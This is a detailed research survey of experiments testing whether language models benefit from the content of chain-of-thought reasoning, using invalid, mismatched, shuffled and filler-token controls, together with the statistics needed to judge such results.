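Keeping only the questions that a model failed without a chain can produce an apparent gain even if the chain is useless. Models often sample their answers with some randomness. A question that a model gets right half the time has a 50% chance of being put in the "failed" set, and the model then has a 50% chance of getting it right on the next attempt, even with a useless chain. Researchers who select questions this way need to measure the baseline again in a fresh run.

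### Small benchmarks and paired tests

Each problem on a 30-problem AIME test is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the total gain is 40 points, or 12 problems, one lucky answer changes the residual share by about 8 percentage points.

Accuracy on such small tests also varies widely between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the smallest tests. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one model's accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70%. These models wrote new chains in every run. Experiments that insert the same stored chains each time avoid much of this variation, but their results still depend on which chains the researchers collected.

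Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise: which answers are sampled for a question, and which questions are chosen. Averaging over more answers to each question reduces only the first. Pairing, which means comparing two conditions on the same questions, can reduce the second, because a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions. Wang gives the example of two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference between them must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and only 2 to 4 points if it also averages over answers.

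For paired comparisons of this kind, Ballon and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the two conditions agree. If *g* is the number of questions gained and *l* the number lost, the test statistic is

(*g* − *l*)² ÷ (*g* + *l*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. When fewer than 25 questions change, they use an exact version, which works like asking how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided result.

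Suppose the invented experiment had 100 questions. If the mismatched chain lost 6 correct answers and gained none, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost 11 and gained 5, the p-value is 0.21. Accuracy falls by six points in both cases. If the second case had the same percentages but 1,000 questions, the chain would lose 110 and gain 50. The statistic would be 22.5, and a split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance. A non-significant result on 100 questions doesn't show that a control has no effect.

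Repeated runs add less information than new questions do. Chen and colleagues' 300 AIME chains come from 30 problems, and Ballon and colleagues' 594 GPQA Diamond results per model come from running 198 questions three times. Chen and colleagues give a standard error of at most 2.9 points for AIME, which treats all 300 results as independent. If all ten chains for a problem succeeded or failed together, the standard error could be as high as 9.1 points. The true figure is probably in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever practicable. When questions come in groups, it also recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related results. Clustered standard errors also suit repeated chains for the same problem.

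The residual share needs its own margin of error, because both gains used to calculate it are uncertain. One way to estimate this margin is to draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate all three accuracies and the share, and do this thousands of times. Lyu resamples questions this way and reports a range of 77% to 87% around a pooled share of 82%.

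### Measures finer than accuracy

Accuracy changes only when the model's top choice changes. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 20% without a chain and 35% with a control chain, but ranks another option higher both times. Its answer is wrong in both conditions, even though the control chain made the correct option more likely. Ballon and colleagues record the probability of every option, so they can detect such shifts.

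The probability of the correct letter can fall even if the model's preferences among the options stay the same, because some probability can go to tokens that are not answer letters. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B put about 25% of its probability on such tokens after a full chain. Dividing the correct letter's probability by the total for the four letters would remove this effect. Average probabilities can still hide help on some questions and harm on others.

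Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, look inside the model instead of changing the text. At each token, a model computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that later tokens can draw on. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model with the chain and record the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of a fixed answer.
2. Replace the hidden states at the chain's tokens with states from a run without the chain, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this drop *D*(chain).
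3. Do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the chain. Call this drop *D*(control).

If the log-probability rises instead of falling, the drop counts as zero. The index, which they call CoT-mediated influence (CMI), is

CMI = max(0, *D*(chain) − *D*(control)) ÷ max(*D*(chain) + *D*(control), ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The bypass score is 1 − CMI, and a high score is supposed to mean that the answer hardly depends on the chain.

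For example, suppose the log-probability is −2 with everything intact, −5 after the chain's states are replaced, and −3 after the control replacement. The drops are 3 and 1, so the CMI is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5, and the bypass score is also 0.5. Subtracting the control drop matters because replacing any hidden states may disrupt a model. If the control drop were also 3, the CMI would be zero.

The index measures relative size, so drops of 0.3 and 0.1 also give 0.5. Drops of 0.01 and 0 would give a perfect 1, which is why Sathyanarayanan and colleagues disregard very small effects. A chain that makes the answer less likely scores zero, the same as one with no influence, so the index can't detect harm. It also can't separate content from format, because replacing the chain's hidden states removes the influence of both.

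They tested eight short prompts on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Averaged over all the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation), the CMI was zero for both factual questions, between 0 and 0.125 for the three arithmetic problems, and between 0 and 0.56 for the three logic problems. Two of the arithmetic problems reached the maximum of 1 at some layers, so a low average doesn't mean the chain had no influence.

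The measurements may also be unreliable. For the problem (23 + 17) × 3, the intact chain states that 40 × 3 = 120, yet the model gave the answer "120" a log-probability of about −21, which is a probability of less than one in a billion. This may be because the published prompts, with and without the chain, already end with the final answer. If the model had to produce the answer again after that, the test did not measure ordinary question answering.

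## What happens when the worked examples in a prompt carry irrelevant or disordered reasoning?

Researchers first applied these controls to the worked examples in prompts, which in 2022 were the usual way to get a model to write a chain of thought. The first experiments used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Codex and Google's PaLM, and follow-ups in 2024 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of these models have long been superseded, so their scores are little guide to what a current model can do, but researchers borrowed heavily from the designs of these experiments in later work.

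Earlier work on simpler tasks, such as classifying text, had found that random labels in the examples barely lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues asked whether the reasoning in worked examples mattered as little.

### Relevance and coherence

They divided each chain into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are what a model has to pass through to reach the answer. In arithmetic these are numbers and equations, and in factual questions they are the names of people or places. Language templates are the remaining words, which relate those objects to each other. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The equation 32 + 42 = 74 is a bridging object, and the words "in total they had" belong to a template.

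A component has relevance if it comes from the example's own question. It has coherence if it is in a sensible order, so that no step depends on a later one. Wang and colleagues destroyed each property separately:

- To make the numbers irrelevant, they replaced those from the question with random ones and recalculated the later steps, so the arithmetic stayed correct.
- To make the templates irrelevant, they took the wording of another problem's solution and inserted the original numbers.
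- To destroy coherence, they shuffled the numbers, the templates or both.

In a further condition, called invalid reasoning, the worked examples contained steps written by hand that started from the question's facts but didn't lead to the answer, followed by the right answer.

Each prompt contained eight examples, all altered in the same way. The model answered 800 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the baseline, the examples had questions and answers but no chains, so the model answered immediately. The table shows the results for text-davinci-002 and the share of the 33.1-point total gain that each version kept.

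| Version of the examples | What happens to Leah's chain | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | Only the answer, 39 | 15.4 | 0% |
| Original chain | 32 + 42 = 74, and 74 − 35 = 39 are left | 48.5 | 100% |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 | 73% |
| Numbers shuffled | Leah starts with 74, and 42 are left at the end | 35.8 | 62% |
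| Templates irrelevant | The same sums, but about the length of Patricia's hair | 32.8 | 53% |
| Numbers irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50 chocolates, and 50 − 29 = 21 are left | 27.5 | 37% |
| Templates shuffled | The sisters eat before anyone has counted the chocolates | 25.8 | 31% |
| Both shuffled | Numbers and wording are both out of order | 23.1 | 23% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair, with 19 + 31 = 50 and 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0 | −13% |

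The best-known result is that invalid reasoning preserved over 80% of performance (39.5 is 81% of 48.5), but it preserved only 73% of the gain. The nine-point loss is very unlikely to be chance. The model got 134 questions right only with the original examples and 62 right only with the invalid ones. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 26.4 for that split, far above the threshold for significance.

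Invalid chains are also less corrupted than their name suggests. The chain about Leah still uses 32, 42 and 35, stays on the topic of chocolates, proceeds step by step and ends in 39. Its first step is true, because the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah. The condition removes most of the logic but leaves relevance and coherence largely intact, and the rest of the table shows that those two properties mattered more than the logic did.

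Relevance mattered more than order for numbers, but order mattered more for templates, apparently because the model copied the disordered wording in its examples. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of the chains it wrote after seeing shuffled templates, and 14 had incoherent wording.

The model also copied irrelevance from the examples. When both components were irrelevant, 15 of 20 checked chains were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. Wang and colleagues suspect that these subjects were common in the mathematical text the model had learned from. Accuracy could fall below the baseline because every example contained reasoning that ignored its question, and a model that followed this pattern would ignore the real question too.

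Replacing the numbers also makes the chain about Leah end in a wrong answer, 21, whereas the baseline examples give right answers. Some of the loss in the two conditions with irrelevant numbers could therefore come from the wrong answers rather than the irrelevant reasoning.

### How the effect depends on the model

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

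| Model | No chain | Original | Invalid | Both shuffled | Both irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on many tasks, including arithmetic with chains of thought. It kept the whole gain under every alteration. Examples about Patricia's hair worked as well as the originals, apparently because any example with steps was enough to trigger a skill the model already had. After those examples, the model's own chains still addressed the real question, containing 71% of the intermediate numbers in the reference solutions, compared with 72% after intact examples. For text-davinci-002, the same figure fell from 44% to 10%.

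Partly relevant reasoning can be enough, as the results for text-davinci-003 show. Irrelevant numbers alone lowered its score by 7.3 points and irrelevant templates alone by 2.7, but the two together lowered it by 38.3. An example that reasons about Patricia's hair using the numbers from a question about Leah still shows that a chain should use the numbers in the question. When the numbers are irrelevant too, nothing connects the chain to the question. The older text-davinci-002 lost more from each change alone, 21.0 and 15.7 points, and these losses nearly add up to its combined loss of 37.5.

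The pattern was similar but milder on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining facts. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. With text-davinci-002, invalid reasoning kept 76% of the gain and wholly irrelevant reasoning kept 13%. With text-davinci-003, irrelevant reasoning kept 69%.

### Altered symbols and wrong equations

A few months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) had made smaller changes to worked examples in *Text and Patterns*, testing mainly a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. On GSM8K, the model solved 10.1% of the problems when the examples had no chains of thought and 27.4% when they did.

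Replacing the numbers in the examples with Greek letters left accuracy at 25.7% and preserved 90% of the gain. Using wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, left accuracy at 24.4% (83% of the gain), and removing the equations left it at 21.5% (66%). With equations and no words, accuracy was 10.0% and there was no gain. The examples therefore needed some explanation in words, but the equations did not have to be correct.

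The Greek-letter result is weaker evidence than it appears because, as Wang and colleagues point out, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the example questions to match, so each chain still fitted its question. A better test of relevance is the condition that pairs a question about Shawn's toys with a chain about Teddy's cookies but keeps the right numbers. Accuracy was 16.6%, retaining 38% of the gain. The model often changed the subject in the same way, for instance writing about sweaters when asked about apples.

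One task was an exception to the general finding that errors in the examples do little harm. The model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The chain names the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and the sentence is plausible if they match. The model scored 93.7% with correct chains in the examples and 71.1% without chains. When the chains named the wrong sport for the action, it scored 46.0%, slightly below chance, probably because comparing the two sports is the whole task. An example that pairs two different sports with the answer "yes" demonstrates the opposite of the right rule, whereas a wrong sum in a word problem still leaves the general method visible.

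### Were the tasks too few and too easy?

Critics objected that these findings came from a few relatively easy tasks. If a model hardly needs to learn anything from the examples, errors in them can't hurt its performance much.

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, on BIG-Bench Hard. This benchmark has 23 tasks, ranging from evaluating logical expressions to understanding dates, on which the best models of the time had scored below the average human rater. Each task has about 200 to 250 questions. The prompts included three worked examples per task, either all with valid chains of thought, all with invalid ones, or all with none.

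One of the invalid chains contains the argument that English does not allow multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". Another has the claim that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today is 11/12/2018. All of them still end in the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote each one once and did not adjust it to improve the score.

Averaged over all the tasks, prompts with invalid chains scored slightly below those with valid chains and above those with no chains. The ranking varied between tasks, though, and Codex improved mostly on algorithmic tasks, with small gains or even losses on tasks involving ordinary language. An average over such different tasks can hide some where validity matters a great deal, as it did for the sports sentences.

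While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published chains for at least three of the 23 tasks already contained mistakes. One replaced −41 with −61 for no reason, then multiplied −61 by −3 and gave 123, the correct product for −41. The people who wrote the prompts confirmed the errors. Models had therefore been improving with partly invalid examples before anyone corrupted the examples on purpose.

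This answers the objection about the number and difficulty of tasks, but only for invalid reasoning. The invalid chains were still relevant and coherent in Wang and colleagues' sense. For instance, the one about double negatives begins with a correct reminder of the order of operations and works through the given expression. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test chains from other problems or chains in a random order.

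A task can be hard because the model applies a known method unreliably, or because it has to learn the method from the examples. Errors in the examples should do more harm in the second case. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on that case in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, using a dataset called NoRa. One of its tasks is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 6 + 7 is written 14.

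GPT-3.5 solved 46.4% of these sums with three correct examples and 7.2% with none. Zhou and colleagues then inserted false steps into the examples but left their answers correct. Accuracy fell to 23.2% when about two of every ten steps were false, and to 6.0%, slightly lower than with no examples, when about six of every fourteen were. Irrelevant facts, such as the names of the five oceans, lowered accuracy less, to 39.3% and 26.6% at the same two levels.

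This result is consistent with the one from GSM8K. Text-davinci-002 was presumably trained on a great deal of ordinary arithmetic and could do it despite bad examples, while GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on the examples to learn how carrying works in base 9. Robustness to invalid examples is therefore better evidence of what a model learned in training than of how chains of thought work in general.

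### Re-pairing questions, chains and answers

Zhou and colleagues also ran a control close to a mismatched chain. They rotated either the questions, the chains or the answers among the three examples, without changing their wording. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. The commands task translates instructions such as "turn around right" into a sequence of actions, and its harder version uses test sequences longer than those in the examples.

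| Task | No examples | Intact | Questions moved | Chains moved | Answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 21.6 | 21.1 |
| Commands, equal length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Commands, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

Moving the questions leaves each chain with its own answer, but both now follow the wrong question. In base 9, this lowered the score by less than one point. Moving the chains lowered it by 12 points, probably because each chain then led to a different answer from the one given in its example.

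Chains moved from other questions kept 70% of the examples' benefit in base 9, 88% in base 11 and all of it for commands of equal length. The irrelevant chains tested with text-davinci-002 also came from other questions, but their share was −13%. The models and tasks differed, but the moved chains were also more relevant to their new questions. A chain moved from one base-9 sum to another still shows how to add in base 9, while a chain about Patricia's hair shows nothing useful about counting chocolates. We therefore can't attribute the high shares to format alone.

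On family relations, where the model had to work out, for example, how someone is related to their son's sister's uncle, re-pairing removed the entire benefit, which was only 5.7 points. The baseline also differs from Wang and colleagues' in that the model saw no examples but could still reason step by step. The table therefore measures what the examples add, which is less than the full difference between reasoning and answering immediately.

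### Why these results are mostly about priming

Even an intact worked example contains nothing specific to the test question, so the whole 33.1-point gain in Wang and colleagues' main experiment must come from what the examples lead the model to write. Altering the examples tests which of their features are needed to prompt that writing.

The model text-davinci-002 usually wrote sound reasoning after invalid examples. When its final answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always valid, and the chains looked like those it wrote after intact examples. Its mistakes were similar too. Wang and colleagues compared 20 problems it solved only with intact examples with 20 it solved only with invalid ones. Calculation errors caused 20% of the failures in each group, and misunderstanding the problem caused most of the rest.

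Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied the content of the example separately from that of the model's own chain of thought. GPT-4 had to decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored zero for most shift sizes when asked to answer directly. It averaged 32% when the prompt included an example that decoded "fgnl" to "stay" one letter at a time.

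Researchers first corrupted only the worked example in the prompt. In one version, the four steps gave the random letters w, a, b and i, but the example still gave "stay" as the answer. In another, the prompt described a shift of 13 places but the example used 14. GPT-4 remained about as accurate as before.

They then kept the steps but replaced each decoded letter in the example with an asterisk, and told GPT-4 to do the same in its own chain. In one version, they also told it to think about each letter without writing it down. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of answering directly. Wrong letters in the example did little harm, but GPT-4 had to write actual letters in its own chain to benefit from the reasoning.

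Wrong letters may have been harmless partly because the prompt stated the rule in words and GPT-4 already had some knowledge of such ciphers. The base-9 results show that flawed examples can mislead a model that has less to rely on. Still, the comparison shows that the look of the examples prompts the model to write a chain, whose content then helps with the answer. Whether the look of reasoning can help without new content is a separate question, and testing it requires a forced answer.

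### Newer models

The closest repetition on newer models is *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025). They tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. They replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". In most settings accuracy hardly fell. They did not test coherent chains from other problems, so their experiment doesn't show whether irrelevant examples would lead these models off the subject, as they did with text-davinci-002.

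The result is also less informative than it sounds, because intact examples didn't help either. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, and with that instruction the models usually did as well or better without examples. A control that alters the examples therefore can't show which part of them produces a gain.

Examples seemed to help at first only because of how answers were scored. The standard program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in a box, where the program could miss it. The examples taught the models to finish in the form the program required. Under that scoring, accuracy fell step by step as Cheng and colleagues blanked out more of the examples, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the examples' reasoning mattered. Once the program could extract boxed answers, the prompt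 without examples scored higher than the prompt with them.

Under the corrected scoring, examples still helped weaker and older models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. This fits the earlier difference between text-davinci-002 and Flan-PaLM, where the model with more training in reasoning depended less on the content of the examples.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their error counts suggest that the examples still have some effect. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 92 GSM8K questions wrong only when it had no examples, and another 91 wrong only when it had eight. The examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 of 1,319 questions, although the total score changed by only one question. Some of those changes may be arbitrary, since almost any change to a prompt can alter some answers, but a model that ignored the examples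 entirely would have given the same answers. For models of about this size, *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) likewise reports that reliance on the examples increased with their number, and that results were less stable when their quality was low.

Good examples can considerably lower the accuracy of models trained specifically to reason at length. *From Harm to Help* selected examples similar to each test question, with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and gave them to five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

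Part of the harm arose after the models had finished reasoning. When two of them wrote a chain with the example in view but gave the final answer without it, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed below the level with no examples. The examples did contain something useful, as GPT-4.1's AIME accuracy rose from 34% to 48% when it first compared the example with the new question, extracted a general strategy, and then reasoned without the example in view. That procedure also gave the model more text and more steps, so the strategy may not account for the whole gain.

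## Does reading another problem's reasoning, or random text, improve a model's answers?

In experiments on worked examples, the model is free to write its own chain. Ballon and colleagues instead supplied the chain and forced an answer. They tested five open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. The number before the "B" is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model first wrote a full chain for every question in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The researchers then gave the model the question followed by the first 10% of the chain, the first 20% and so on, and asked for an immediate one-letter answer each time. They also replaced each partial chain with three substitutes of the same length: random tokens, a mismatched chain and shuffled tokens.

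Accuracy rose as the models read more of their original chains, with the steepest gains over the last 40%. Some of that late rise may come from models copying an answer already stated in the chain. In one gpt-oss-20b chain for a question about which of four planets is densest, the correct letter first appears as the answer in the last third.

The table gives each model's accuracy without a chain, and the change in percentage points after it read a full-length chain or substitute.

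| Test and model | No chain (%) | Original | Random tokens | Mismatched | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 | +25.1 | −0.2 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 | +30.8 | −3.9 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
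| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4 | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

The original chains raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Random tokens changed it by between −3.9 and +4.2 points. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, they changed it by at most 1.6 points. Qwen3-4B's gain of 4.2 points is significant at the 5% level, but that test treats repeated runs of the same questions as independent. Length alone therefore explains very little of the accuracy these models gained from the original chains.

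Mismatched chains changed accuracy by between −18.4 and +3.0 points. Only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gained from them, both on GPQA Diamond, and both gained slightly more from random tokens. Across the ten combinations of model and test, a mismatched chain beat random tokens only once, by 0.9 points. Any benefit from the look of reasoning was too small to offset the harm that came with it.

Mismatched chains hurt gpt-oss-20b most on both tests. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-120b also lost more than 13 points, about twice as much as the two smaller Qwen3 models. On GPQA Diamond, only gpt-oss-20b's loss was statistically significant.

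Shuffled tokens raised accuracy in all ten cases, by 0.3 to 10.8 points, which is between 1% and 39% of the total gain. They also beat random tokens every time, by 1.4 to 12.4 points, a useful comparison because any scrambled text may disrupt a model. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, its own shuffled tokens gave almost no improvement over no chain, but random tokens lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, so accuracy was about 4 points higher with its own tokens than with the same amount of random ones. Some of that difference could come from subject vocabulary and some from answer letters that survive the shuffle, and a single token shuffle can't separate the two.

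All these answers were single letters, which a model can guess or copy. A mismatched chain might do less damage when the answer is a long expression unlike anything in that chain. Ballon and colleagues also did not test closed frontier models, which could react differently. Most importantly, the models only read the substitutes, so we can't infer from these results what happens when a model writes irrelevant reasoning on its own, or after it has been trained on such reasoning.

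### Why can a mismatched chain do harm?

Ballon and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the wrong question can mislead a model, but they did not test how. The model may adopt the donor's conclusion. If the donor's chain favours option C, for example, the model may answer C even though C is a different answer in the new question. The donor chain's different subject may also distract the model from the question, whatever that chain concludes.

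There is some evidence that models copy answers from the reasoning they are given. Garcia found that models often follow a wrong stated answer even when the steps before it are correct. Ballon and colleagues gave a model part of another model's chain about the same question, using cases where the other model was wrong at that point. When the new model had to answer GPQA Diamond questions immediately, it repeated the wrong answer in 28% to 51% of cases after a fifth of the chain, and in 50% to 66% after four fifths. When it could continue freely before answering, these rates fell to 15–33% and 30–57%. However, two models can make the same mistake independently, and the experiment did not measure how often they would have agreed without the shared text. The chains were also about the right question, so the model had a good reason to trust them.

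The mismatched chains offered less to copy, because cutting them to length usually removed their conclusions. But a chain can favour an option well before it ends. The one about planets calls "option c" the likely winner before the halfway point. (The correct letter is D, because the question lists the planets a second time in a different order, so a model that copied from the first half would probably get it wrong.)

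Models also may not automatically copy the answer a chain points to. Wang and Wei used chains about the right question but replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Models chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped chains of thought between questions from MMLU, an older test with four options per question. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

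| Model | Own chain (%) | Another question's chain (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 |

If the four letters are about equally common, a model that always copied the donor's answer would be right about 25% of the time and would change about 75% of its answers. Llama 2 and Falcon 3 come very close to both figures, but so would a model that was confused and guessed. The experiment also lacks a baseline without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from harm done by the donor's reasoning and how much from the loss of a useful chain.

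Zhang and colleagues made the same swap in models they had trained to reason with five hidden vectors instead of words, and accuracy changed by no more than 3.4 points. Swapping intermediate steps does not always lower accuracy much, so the damage from swapping text chains suggests that models use the content of the text.

The evidence that irrelevant reasoning distracts models comes mainly from tests in which the model continues freely from it. Yang and colleagues first asked models directly whether a chain was about the question in front of them, and the larger ones almost always recognised an irrelevant chain. Accuracy fell sharply when the same chains were placed at the start of the models' own reasoning. In 29 of the 30 failures the researchers inspected, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it rechecked a step of the other problem without noticing that it was working on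 the wrong one. Telling the models to look out for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after an irrelevant chain raised accuracy by at most 13 points, far less than the models had lost.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models did worse after short pieces of irrelevant reasoning. Given the first tenth of an irrelevant chain, the smallest DeepSeek R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-14B's larger losses on MMLU-Pro fit this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b lost less than gpt-oss-20b. The comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues' models went wrong by writing more about the wrong problem, which a model can't do when it is forced to answer.

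MMLU-Pro has 14 subject categories, including law, history and physics, while GPQA Diamond covers only biology, chemistry and physics. A random donor from MMLU-Pro is therefore more likely to be on a remote subject. Mismatched chains did more harm on MMLU-Pro, as we would expect if they distract the model. However, the tests also differ in difficulty and number of options, so this evidence is only suggestive.

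Ballon and colleagues recorded the probability of every option, so researchers could check for copying without a new experiment. They could take the questions for which the donor's chain favours a wrong letter and count how often the model's wrong answers match that letter. With nine wrong options out of ten, about one in nine would match by chance, so a much higher rate would suggest copying. To test for distraction as well, researchers would have to vary the donor chain's conclusion and subject separately.

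| Change to the donor's chain | Prediction if the model copies | Prediction if the subject distracts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every sign of a preferred option | The loss shrinks | The loss remains |
| Replace the preferred option with the correct letter | Accuracy rises above the baseline | Little changes |
| Take a donor from the same subject | Little changes | The loss shrinks |

Both could be true, perhaps for different models. The test would work best with complete donor chains, because truncating them already makes copying harder.

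### Is meaningless text inert?

Random tokens may not be a true placebo, even though their effect is small, because a model still does a full forward pass for each one. Whether it can use that computation has depended on the model. *Reading Between the Dots* recounts the earlier results. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and found no benefit. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* showed that small models could learn to use dots, but only after special training on problems that split into parallel parts. By 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had found that some large commercial models benefit from filler without any such training.

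*Reading Between the Dots* extends this to two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The models had to answer immediately after the filler, which was usually dots or a counting sequence. The table shows their percentage accuracy without filler and with a suitable amount of it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
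| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter in an unstated name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Linked equations | Each variable is defined by the one before it | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The researchers then looked for the missing steps inside the model using the logit lens. This technique passes the hidden state at some layer and position directly through the model's final output stage, to show which token that state would favour. For the tungsten question, the two atomic numbers are 74 and 6. In problems like this, the first number tended to show up at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When a model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

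The same technique can recover intermediate values that aren't known in advance. The researchers collected as candidates the tokens that stood out across all the dots for a question. In problems the model had answered correctly, the intermediate values were among the top two candidates 35% to 85% of the time, depending on the task and model. A second language model, shown the 50 strongest candidates but not the question, identified the values in 82% to 94% of cases.

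A model may contain a value without using it. To test for use, the researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on one question but replaced its stored states at the row of 100 dots with those from another question. The two questions added the same number to different facts. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is close to a mismatched chain, except that the visible dots are identical in both conditions and only the computation the model has already done at them differs.

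Some gains from filler can't be explained by hidden work on the question, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that counting up from 1 after the question raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have been using those tokens to work on the multiplication. The filler may have changed how the model spread its attention, or just the position at which it answered.

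The benefit also varies widely between models and tasks. With ten worked examples in the prompt, counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. The largest apparent improvement, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of attempts when asked to produce counting filler. The researchers had to discard those attempts, and the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

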